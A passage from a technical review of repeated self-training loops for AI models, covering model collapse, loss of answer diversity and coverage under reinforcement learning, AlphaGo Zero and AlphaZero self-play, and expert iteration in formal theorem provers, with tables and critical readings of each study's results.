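How soon this happens depends on how the loop uses the problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes an experiment on problems that a model already solves nearly every time. The model starts from the opening of one of its rare failed attempts and has to recover. Average accuracy on several tests peaked at 44.5 percent after 600 training steps, and another 600 steps with the same openings brought no improvement. The experimenters then collected new failures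 from the improved model, on 2,124 problems that it solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Training on the openings of these failures raised accuracy further.

Wu and colleagues' hints did the same for problems at the other extreme, although 50 of the 197 remained unsolved. A plateau on a fixed set of problems is therefore due to the data as much as to the loop. These experiments do not show how long the same loops would keep improving with a steady supply of new problems of the right difficulty.

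## Loss of diversity, and whether later rounds solve new problems

Sharpening alone can raise a model's score without making any new problems solvable. A loop that only sharpens has to stop improving once the model reliably solves everything within its coverage, and it may stop earlier if each round also makes the model's answers less varied. Loops with no filter show how much variety repeated training removes by itself.

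### Repeated training without a filter

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects in later models, an effect called model collapse. Rare content tends to disappear first, because a finite sample is most likely to miss it.

Keeping the original data limits the damage, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model estimates an average from 1,000 measurements, then generates 1,000 new measurements around its estimate. If each round uses just the newest data, every round adds a sampling error of the same size, and after ten rounds the expected squared error is ten times the first model's. If each round adds the new data to the old, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool, so it adds a hundredth as much to the expected squared error as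 the first batch did. The total after ten rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or 1.55 times the first model's error, and it stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports this contrast in actual training runs, where collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. But the pooled estimate in the example is still worse than the first one, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulation leaves a poorer final model than training on the real data alone. Accumulation prevents a runaway decline but does not itself improve the model.

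Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether several models could correct each other's errors. They split a fixed dataset between 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, pooled what the copies wrote, and divided the pool among them for the next round. They then measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. With OPT-125M, a single model did best in runs of fewer than four rounds. Over ten rounds four models did best, and over 20 rounds the best number was higher still. The models are tiny by current standards, but the best design for a short run was not the best for a longer one, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments that stop after three rounds.

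#### Ten generations with and without a filter

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. One version of the loop kept every passage, and another kept a random 70 percent. A third kept the 70 percent that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest on tests of whether a reader could extract facts from the passage, find it consistent and summarise it faithfully. Every generation restarted from the original model.

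The table shows two measures for LLaMA-2-7B. Systematicity is the correlation between how similar sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in form. COGS tests whether a model can interpret familiar words in new combinations.

| Measure | Filter | Seed data | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 7 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | None | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
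| Systematicity | Quality | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| COGS | None | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| COGS | Quality | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Even the unfiltered loop improved for three generations before falling well below its starting point. Random filtering ended at a systematicity of 0.33, about the same as no filter, so discarding data helped only when the data was chosen by quality. Guo, Wu and Yiu write that the quality filter sustains systematicity, which is fair relative to the other two versions, but the quality-filtered loop also peaked, at generation 5, and had declined slightly by generation 10.

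The unfiltered loop lost rare forms faster than common ones. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original variety, measured by entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by generation 3, but "went" mostly survived to the end. Irregular verb forms fell by 43 percent without a filter and by 15 percent with the quality filter.

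#### Nine generations of shrinking gains

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, describe a loop in which the model kept improving. Their method, KITE, uses a model's mistakes to estimate which skills are weak, then has the model write many new questions that exercise them. Like R-Zero, it favours questions on which the model's answers disagree moderately with one another. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved on all four benchmarks through nine generations, though the gains gradually shrank.

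The gains were small, and the loop relied heavily on the original human data, which it kept throughout, and on checked answers from GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model. After five generations, the model's average score had risen from 46.3 to 48.4 percent, but training on the human data alone had already brought it to 47.5. Across the five models Luo and colleagues tested, adding the synthetic data raised scores by 0.7 to 1.0 points over the human data alone. Nine gains in a row are still unusual, and they show that performance need not plateau by the fourth round when new questions keep arriving and a good labeller answers them.

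Choosing questions based on the model's weaknesses mattered most. Without that step, Llama-3-8B-Instruct finished at 43.2 percent, slightly below its score before any training. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary synthetic data made this model better at skills it already had, such as solving problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, which may not show in an average score.

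### Three training methods on four benchmarks

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for the same kind of hidden loss in loops with an answer key. They tested LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Each loop began by fine-tuning the model on the benchmark's solutions. In every later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each training problem. One method then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, another used DPO to make correct answers more likely than incorrect ones, and a third alternated between the two.

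The table gives accuracy after the initial fine-tuning, followed by the best accuracy in any later round and the method that reached it.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 74.1 (alternating) | 73.4 → 79.9 (DPO) | 75.4 → 80.5 (alternating) |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 (fine-tuning) | 61.8 → 72.8 (alternating) | 66.4 → 73.3 (alternating) |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 (fine-tuning) | 11.6 → 17.6 (alternating) | 15.3 → 18.7 (fine-tuning) |
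| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 (DPO) | 35.2 → 37.0 (DPO) | 44.2 → 46.4 (DPO) |

Accuracy levelled off or declined slightly after four or five rounds. No method was best in every case, and picking the best of several rounds and methods makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

#### Were the newly solved problems new?

Wu, Li and Liu collected the test problems that a later Mistral-7B model solved with its single most likely answer and the first fine-tuned model did not. When they gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each of these problems, it solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the loop hardly taught the model to solve new problems and mostly made it better at selecting among answers it could already give.

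The test is uninformative on CommonsenseQA because each question has five options, so random guessing would find the right answer within 64 attempts more than 99.99 percent of the time. It is much more informative on MBPP, where chance rarely produces a working program.

The test also includes only problems that the later model solved in one attempt. It would usually miss a problem that the earlier model could not solve and the later model solves once in 30 attempts, as well as one that the later model can no longer solve. Finding such problems requires giving both models many attempts at every problem.

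#### Less variety, and a wider gap between easy and hard

Wu, Li and Liu also measured how varied Mistral-7B's 50 answers to each problem were. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, used a separate language model to compare the answers' meanings, and, for mathematics, counted distinct equations. All three measures fell from round to round under all three training methods, for both correct and incorrect answers. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning.

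Wu, Li and Liu also trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning and the alternating method reduced overall accuracy, while DPO raised it. Under all three methods, the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened as a percentage of accuracy on the easiest. They interpret this as progress on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but their measure does not quite establish that. If accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent on the easiest problems and stays at 10 percent on the hardest, the measure still rises from 75 to 80 percent.

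### Wording, solutions and coverage

"Diversity" here refers to at least three properties: variety in wording, variety in solutions, and coverage. When asked for 15 percent of 80, a model varies the wording if it writes "0.15 × 80 = 12" with different sentences around it. It varies the solution if it instead takes a tenth of 80 and adds half of that again. Coverage is a property of a whole problem set rather than of the answers to one problem.

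The three measures can change independently. Distinct word sequences mostly measure variety in wording, while distinct equations come closer to measuring variety in solutions. A model can lose ten phrasings of one method and still solve the same problems, but if it loses the only method that works on a certain kind of problem, it loses coverage, even if the wording of its remaining answers is as varied as before. Luo and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature made their generated questions more varied on the surface but not reliably more useful for training.

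Variety of solutions and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves a task in two of eight attempts, with two different programs. After a round of training, it solves the task in five of eight attempts, with four different programs. The number of distinct solutions has doubled, partly because there are more correct answers to count. Over the same round, the model's success rate on a harder task has dropped from 1 in 50 attempts to 1 in 500. The harder task seldom contributed any solutions, so this drop barely affects the count, but the chance of solving the task within 64 attempts has fallen from 73 to 12 percent.

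### A small language with an exact checker

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) found this combination in a real loop. The tasks come from a small programming language for transforming text. The model sees two examples, such as "Zoe Lee" becoming "L" and "Al Roy" becoming "R", and has to write a program that extracts the first letter of the surname. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model has not seen. Another program chosen at random fits the visible examples only 0.5 percent of the time, so lucky passes are rare. The loop uses no larger model.

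Strozzi ran two rounds of filtered self-training on Qwen3-4B. Each round trained only on correct programs that the latest model had written for new tasks. Strozzi used two fixed tests of 200 tasks, one easy and one hard. The easy test had programs of up to three components, and the hard test had programs of up to four, more than any in training. The main score was pass@8.

In the original run, measured on six splits of the examples, the gain on easy tasks shrank from 6.4 points to 2.3, but the gain on hard tasks grew from 3.2 to 3.9. Growing gains would be expected if progress in one round led to more progress in the next, so Strozzi repeated the experiment with four independent training runs.

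| Tasks | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Hard | 5.1 points | 2.8 points |

On average, the gains shrank on both tests, but the slowdown on hard tasks was not uniform. On the split Strozzi used for this comparison, the original run gained eight tasks in each round.

#### More solutions, fewer solvable tasks

The results reverse when the models get more attempts. These are the figures for the original run after two rounds:

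| Tasks | Model | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easy | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | Starting model | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts per task, the starting model solved more tasks than the trained model in all four runs and on both tests. The margin was 6 to 13 tasks on the easy test and 7 to 15 on the hard one, so the 13-task difference in the table is at the top of the easy range. Over the same rounds, the number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so monitoring only the training data would have suggested that diversity was improving.

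The model Strozzi calls the "base" was a version of Qwen3-4B already fine-tuned to write programs in this language, not the public model. The comparison shows that self-training narrowed the specialised model's coverage, but not how that model compared with the public model before or after self-training.

#### Do the gains follow the headroom?

Strozzi explains the slowdown by saying that gains depend on how much reachable headroom remains. If that is right, each round should close about the same share of the distance between the current pass@8 and the starting model's pass@64. Using the average gains from the four runs:

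| Tasks | Round | Distance remaining | Gain | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 22.0 points | 7.2 points | 33% |
| Easy | 2 | 14.8 points | 1.9 points | 13% |
| Hard | 1 | 19.5 points | 5.1 points | 26% |
| Hard | 2 | 14.4 points | 2.8 points | 19% |

On both tests, the second round gained a smaller share of the remaining headroom than the first. If it had gained the same share, it would have added 4.8 points on easy tasks and 3.8 on hard ones.

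Chance could explain the difference, though. With four runs, the standard error of the second-round gain is about 1.4 points on easy tasks and 0.7 on hard ones, so the shortfalls are roughly 2 and 1.5 standard errors, respectively. All four runs also share one measurement of the starting model, and an error in it would shift every first-round gain in the same direction. The data are consistent with smaller gains when there is less headroom, but they can't confirm that gains are proportional to headroom.

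If the extra slowdown is real, lost coverage offers a simple explanation. After two rounds, the trained model's own pass@64 on easy tasks was 61.5 percent, only 8.5 points above its pass@8, down from a gap of 22 points at the start. Pass@8 had risen 7 points and pass@64 had fallen 6.5, so nearly half of the lost headroom for further sharpening never became a gain. On hard tasks, pass@8 rose 8 points and pass@64 fell 5.

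### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards resembles filtered self-training with very short rounds. The model answers a batch of questions, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the correct ones more likely before the next batch. Training usually involves hundreds or thousands of updates, so it shows how coverage changes over many more rounds.

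#### The case that training narrows coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and each got up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. On the Minerva test, the original 32B model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

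They also followed one training run of Qwen2.5-7B. The run used GRPO, the group-sampling form of reinforcement learning that Rad and colleagues analysed. The training set had 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH and the test set had 821 others.

| Training steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
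| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test set, the gains in pass@1 shrank while the losses in pass@256 grew. Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose 14.9 points and pass@256 fell 0.8. Over the last 150, pass@1 rose only 1.2 points and pass@256 fell 2.7. Stopping this run early would have kept most of the pass@1 gain and avoided most of the pass@256 loss.

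Part of the initial jump probably comes from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the original models no worked examples, and they note that without examples these models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers. The original models had this disadvantage at every k, which makes their lead at large k more striking.

A model given 256 attempts could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is much harder.

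They also checked whether the trained model was just less random. When they raised its temperature until its answers were as unpredictable as the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's, so reduced randomness explained only part of the loss. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the original 7B model solved 23 with many attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others.

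By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions by the stronger and much larger DeepSeek-R1, beat its original model at every k. A 7B model can therefore gain broader coverage if it is trained on new solutions from another source.

#### The case that longer training extends it

ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, reported the opposite result on the same measure. As Strozzi describes it, they trained for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. They periodically reset the reference to a newer version of the model, since a fixed reference would eventually limit how far the model could move. Pass@k rose for both small and large k. The trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, and handled graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in its training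 data.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training could eventually overtake the original model, and list continued scaling among the changes that might help. When they added a small drift penalty to GRPO, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. So if ProRL's results hold up, they probably come from the resets, the variety of tasks or the length of training, and not from the penalty alone.

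Strozzi's objection concerns the problems that the original model "never" solved. In the text-transformation experiment, several types of task also seemed to start from zero, but each had at most five examples, and similar types had clearly nonzero success rates in larger samples. The same caution applies to individual problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 28 percent of the time. Some apparent discoveries in any large test will therefore be problems that the original model could already solve occasionally. This explanation is weaker when a trained model goes from no successes to frequent ones on a whole family of larger puzzles.

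#### Evidence from 2026

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, the original model must eventually overtake any trained model with a higher pass@1. If p is a problem's success rate before training and q its rate afterwards, the change in pass@k is the average over problems of

(1 − p)^k − (1 − q)^k.

At large k, the probability that all k attempts fail is close to zero for every problem except those with the lowest success rates. Suppose training changes the success rates on three problems from 50, 30 and 1 percent to 90, 80 and 0.5 percent. Pass@1 rises from 27 to 57 percent, but the original model has the higher pass@k from about nine attempts on. By then both models almost always solve the first two problems, and the original is more likely to solve the third.

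The result depends mostly on the two assumptions. One implies that training lowers the success rate on some problem, and the other implies that the problem with the lowest rate is among those that get worse. If the success rate on the third problem had risen from 1 to 2 percent, the trained model would have stayed ahead at every k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore treats a crossover as evidence of how training moved probability between problems, not as an absolute ceiling on what the model can learn.

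Two explanations of the loss suggest the same remedy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes it to borderline problems, where training may commit to a wrong approach before a rare correct answer is sampled. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to continued training on problems the model has already solved at least once, which adds almost nothing to pass@k at large k and can reduce it. In one experiment, training used only problems with a given number of correct answers out of eight. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the original model's on both benchmarks, while training on problems with higher success rates could lead to progressively larger declines.

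A model can fail a problem eight times in a row and still be able to solve it. With a 5 percent success rate, this happens about two-thirds of the time. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can never extend coverage. It also suggests that reinforcement learning so often fails to extend coverage partly because the usual practice is to train repeatedly on a fixed set of mostly solvable problems.

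The starting point may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning only sharpened a model that had already trained on correct solutions to the same questions. When applied directly to the checkpoint from before that training, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. However, 32 is a modest number of attempts, since in several of Yue and colleagues' comparisons the original model overtook the RL-trained one only after tens or hundreds.

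Recent measurements point in both directions, and the changes in coverage are mostly small:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points of pass@1 while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those are the figures one would get from 20 and then 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.
- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that GRPO lost 6.3 percent of the problems that the original model could solve and newly solved 5.4 percent. The net loss is under one point, and some of the turnover is luck, because two sets of samples from the same model would also disagree about borderline problems.
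- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and pass@256 rose too, from 94.5 to 96.9.

Bangera and Gupta nevertheless conclude that training only sharpened the model, because simple classifiers they trained to detect reasoning mistakes from its internal activations worked about equally well at every checkpoint. That is evidence about only one internal ability and doesn't account for the extra solved problems, although some of those could be guesses because the test is easy and has numerical answers.

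The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' description of ordinary training runs better than their broader conclusion that the original model sets a bound. Training often raises pass@1 substantially while coverage stays flat or falls slightly. But the loss of coverage depends on which problems the training uses and for how long, and at least some training designs appear to extend coverage.

### When lost coverage affects the next round

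The effect of lost coverage depends on how many attempts the loop makes at each problem. Suppose the success rate on a training problem falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The table shows the chance that the problem contributes at least one correct answer to the next round.

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 40% |

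Before coverage fell, the problem was unlikely to yield a correct solution to train on in eight attempts but almost certain to yield one in 256. Now even 256 attempts often won't produce one. Lost coverage therefore does the most harm to loops that sample heavily to reach hard problems.

Loss of diversity need not slow the next round. In Strozzi's experiment, pass@8 rose while pass@64 fell, so a third round with eight attempts per task would have found more tasks to learn from than the first did. The loss would limit later rounds, because a loop that keeps sharpening approaches the coverage of its current model, which had fallen by 5 to 6.5 points.

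Some designs make the loss easier to repair. If the loop keeps correct answers from earlier rounds, the training set still has solutions to problems that the latest model can no longer solve. Restarting from the original model also helps, as long as the data have not narrowed. In the ten-generation experiment by Guo, Wu and Yiu, training restarted from the original model every time, but the generated text still lost most of its rare constructions because each generation was trained only on text from the previous one.

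Lower variety can also weaken the amplification step. Strozzi trained a second model to choose between programs that all fit the two visible examples. This selector raised the share of tasks solved by the chosen program from about 34 to 43 percent, and all of the gain came from tasks where the candidate programs behaved differently on new examples. As self-training progressed, there were fewer such tasks, so the selector could help less often even though it had not become worse at choosing.

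Coverage matters most if the next round brings harder problems. A method that is useless on nine tenths of the current problems may be the only one that works on the next set, and filtered training does little to preserve it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that once no attempt succeeds, the model needs some outside structure before it can resume learning from rewards.

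## Long training runs in games and theorem proving

Some of the longest runs of amplify-and-distill training come from board games, where the rules determine the winner, and from formal mathematics, where a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. AlphaGo Zero's longest run lasted more than a thousand rounds, while most of the language-model loops described so far stopped before ten. The game and theorem-proving systems also amplify by search, which can find a move or a proof that the model would almost never produce in a single attempt.

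### How a game-playing round works

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a Go position and gives a probability P for each move and a prediction v of who will win, from −1 to +1. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), a tree search then runs 1,600 simulations before each move. At every position in a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

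Q + c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N),

where N is the number of times the search has tried the move, N_total is the number of tries for all moves in that position, Q is the average evaluation of the positions that followed, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly tries moves that the network considers likely. As N grows, Q matters more.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70 percent and move B 5 percent. The search begins with A, but the positions that follow look bad, so it turns to B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the network's training target for B is 75 percent. With π for these visit shares and z for the result of the finished game (+1 or −1), training minimises

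(z − v)² − Σ π log P,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term corrects the network's predictions of the winner, and the sum moves its probabilities towards the search's choices.

In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. A newly trained network replaces it only if it wins more than 55 percent of 400 test games. AlphaZero, the more general successor, drops this test and updates a single network continuously (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018).

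AlphaGo Zero also mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25 percent, so that the search may try any legal move. Filtered self-training usually lacks this protection against losing rare answers.

Self-play also keeps the games informative. A program that plays a fixed opponent eventually wins nearly every game and learns little from further wins. It wins about half of the decisive games against an equally strong copy of itself, however good it becomes. In the model of Rad and colleagues, learning is fastest at about that success rate. As both sides improve, they also reach new positions and exploit mistakes that a weaker opponent would miss.

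### Expert iteration in Hex

The Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues show amplification and distillation separately. They began with a tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move on a 9 × 9 board. A network trained to predict the tree search's moves won 87 of 162 games against it without doing any search itself, so distillation had passed on essentially all of the search's strength.

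The network then guided a new search, which won 97 percent of its games against the plain one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 percent. The network had matched the plain search it learned from, and the search it guided was a much stronger teacher for the next round.

The network improved in each of three further rounds, which used 243,000 expert moves each, and results varied little between five training runs. Another version collected only 24,300 new moves per round and trained on the most recent 243,000. For the same computation, these smaller, more frequent rounds worked substantially better because each improvement in the network was used in the search sooner.

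Anthony and colleagues also improved the search by training the network to estimate who was winning. This version became clearly stronger than one that continued training for the same time without the estimates. The final program won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion, when both used 10,000 simulations. The loop worked, but the program was still improving when training stopped, so these runs don't show where the gains level off.

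### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, or about 196 rounds. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds.

Progress was fastest at the start. The smaller network began with random moves and took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues measure strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739. A chart published by DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program, at about 1,900, and random play is far weaker. The smaller network therefore gained well over 1,800 points in a day and a half. The larger one finished its 40 days at 5,185, which is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The pace fell from more than 1,200 points a day to about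 40, though this comparison is very rough because the two runs used different networks and the ratings used different thinking times.

#### The slowdown was not a shortage of amplification

After those 40 days, the larger network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Search therefore still added 2,130 points after more than a thousand rounds. In Song and colleagues' self-checking experiments, by contrast, the gap between filtered and unfiltered answers almost vanished within a few rounds.

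The searches used in training were shorter than five seconds, so their lead over the network alone was probably smaller than 2,130 points, but the late gains averaged only a point or two per round. If the search was still far ahead, training must have been failing to pass on most of its lead. A network that answers immediately apparently could not learn everything the search found.

Silver and colleagues tested the network's contribution more directly by training four designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Replacing an older type of network with a residual design, which makes deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 points. Predicting moves and winners with one network instead of two added about 600 more. Together, these improvements in distillation added roughly 1,200 points without another round of play. The effect of the larger network in the 40-day run is harder to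 isolate, because that run also lasted much longer.

#### Three games, three curves

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on each of three games. The table shows when it overtook a strong earlier program and how it did in a match after training. The last column converts the match result to Elo points.

| Game | Program overtaken | Steps needed | Final match | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 300,000 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | About 50 points |
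| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 | Won 91.2% | About 400 points |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 74,000 | Won 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero | About 80 points over AlphaGo Zero |

In chess, more than half of the training came after AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, yet its final lead was small. Some of this flattening comes from the game itself, because experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale. AlphaZero won about 26 games for every one it lost. Time limits also differed between the training curve, which used one second per move, and the final match, which allowed three hours per game.

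AlphaZero played better when it had more thinking time, without any more training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. A developer can therefore make the finished system stronger by giving it more time, even when another round of training would add almost nothing.

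### Expert iteration against more sampling

A theorem prover has no opponent that improves along with it, and if a theorem is too hard, the prover fails. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the missing opponent with a large set of statements of varied difficulty. They compared repeated training on these statements with spending the same computation on more attempts, which makes theirs the best-controlled early experiment on whether repeated training helps a prover.

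The model had 774 million parameters and wrote proofs for Lean, a proof checker. In each attempt, the model suggested up to 4,096 steps, Lean applied the valid ones and returned what remained to be proved, and the search continued from the most promising positions. Each round consisted of one attempt at each of about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library, followed by retraining the original model on the human proofs and all proofs found so far.

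The table compares the model before the loop and after eight rounds. The last column adds 5,600 generated inequalities to the library theorems, along with 327 exercises that the researchers translated into Lean by hand. The test problems in miniF2F come from school and olympiad competitions.

| Test | Attempts | Before the loop | Library theorems only | With added statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
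| Library theorems | 1 | 56.3% | 62.6% | 61.7% |
| Library theorems | 64 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| miniF2F | 1 | 25.9% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| miniF2F | 64 | 33.6% | 35.2% | 36.6% |

The model improved both with one attempt per problem and with 64, so the loop did not make it more reliable at the expense of how many problems it could solve within 64 attempts. Restarting from the original model and keeping old proofs may have helped.

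#### Shrinking gains without a visible ceiling

Accuracy on library theorems followed a logarithmic curve. If the model before the loop is numbered 1 and the final model 9, each doubling of the number added about 2 points. On this curve, the first round should add 2 points and the eighth about a third of a point. Another 2 points would take nine more rounds.

In the equations of Sun and colleagues, the gains add up to a fixed total. But on a logarithmic curve, the gain from round t is roughly proportional to 1/t, and the sum of the gains keeps growing until the model approaches 100 percent. Eight rounds are too few to predict which curve a longer run would follow, but Polu and colleagues' results show no sign of a plateau.

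Using computation for training helped more than using it for extra attempts. Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that sampled proofs every round but never retrained the model, and counted the theorems that each loop had proved at least once. The loop with training pulled ahead, even after they credited the other loop with all the computation that training had used. They estimated this adjustment by extending a fitted curve instead of running the extra attempts. A little of the lead may also come from pooling results from several models, because different models make different mistakes. Still, the loop with training improved clearly faster.

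#### What the graded statements added

The generated inequalities came in seven difficulty levels, based on how many standard inequalities had to be combined. Polu and colleagues supplied proofs only for 100 separate easy examples. At the hardest level, the loop with training proved six of the 800 statements and the loop without training proved none. If the two loops had been equally good, the one with training would have gotten all six successes only about once in 64 times.

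Six out of 800 is a small success rate, but the experiment shows how a model can progress to harder problems by training on its proofs at one level, finding some at the next, and training on those too. Added problems help most when they lead towards the ones the model is meant to solve. The 327 exercises resembled the miniF2F problems much more closely than library theorems do, and they helped even though the model proved only 100 of them. Together, the additions raised the miniF2F score from 27.2 to 29.6 percent.

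### Recent provers, round by round

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, adapted a 7-billion-parameter olympiad prover to mathematical optimisation, which studies how to find the best value of a function. After two rounds of expert iteration, accuracy on 400 optimisation problems had risen from 13.25 to 28.75 percent with one attempt, and from 32 to 50 percent with 32 attempts. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller later gains to the long proofs among the remaining problems, where a single mistake makes the whole proof fail.

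The move to a new subject probably exaggerates the first gain. The original model had practised mainly on olympiad problems, so it still had to learn the definitions and usual proof steps of optimisation, and once it had learned them, a second round could not repeat that gain. Training directly on textbook proofs made the model worse, apparently because their style was too different from its own. Training on proofs it had found itself worked better, much as Wu and colleagues' restricted hints worked better than complete solutions.

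The searches also still contained useful training data when the later gains shrank. Expert iteration had trained the model only on steps from successful proofs. Li and colleagues then trained it to prefer those steps over alternatives that were invalid or had not led to a proof within the search budget, which raised its single-attempt accuracy from 28.75 to 37.75 percent.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used expert iteration to shorten existing proofs. Their 7-billion-parameter model proposed four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, and Lean checked which were valid. The next round started from the shortest valid proofs. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover that trains on its own verified proofs and successful repairs, and can look up earlier proofs while working on new ones. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems that OProver solved and the average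 percentage by which ProofOptimizer shortened a proof in one attempt. PutnamBench is a set of university competition problems, whose proofs were much longer.

| Model | Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OProver, 8B | miniF2F, solved | 79.5% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| OProver, 32B | miniF2F, solved | 84.7% | 88.1% | 93.3% | – |
| ProofOptimizer | miniF2F, shortened | 17.6% | 33.4% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
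| ProofOptimizer | PutnamBench, shortened | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

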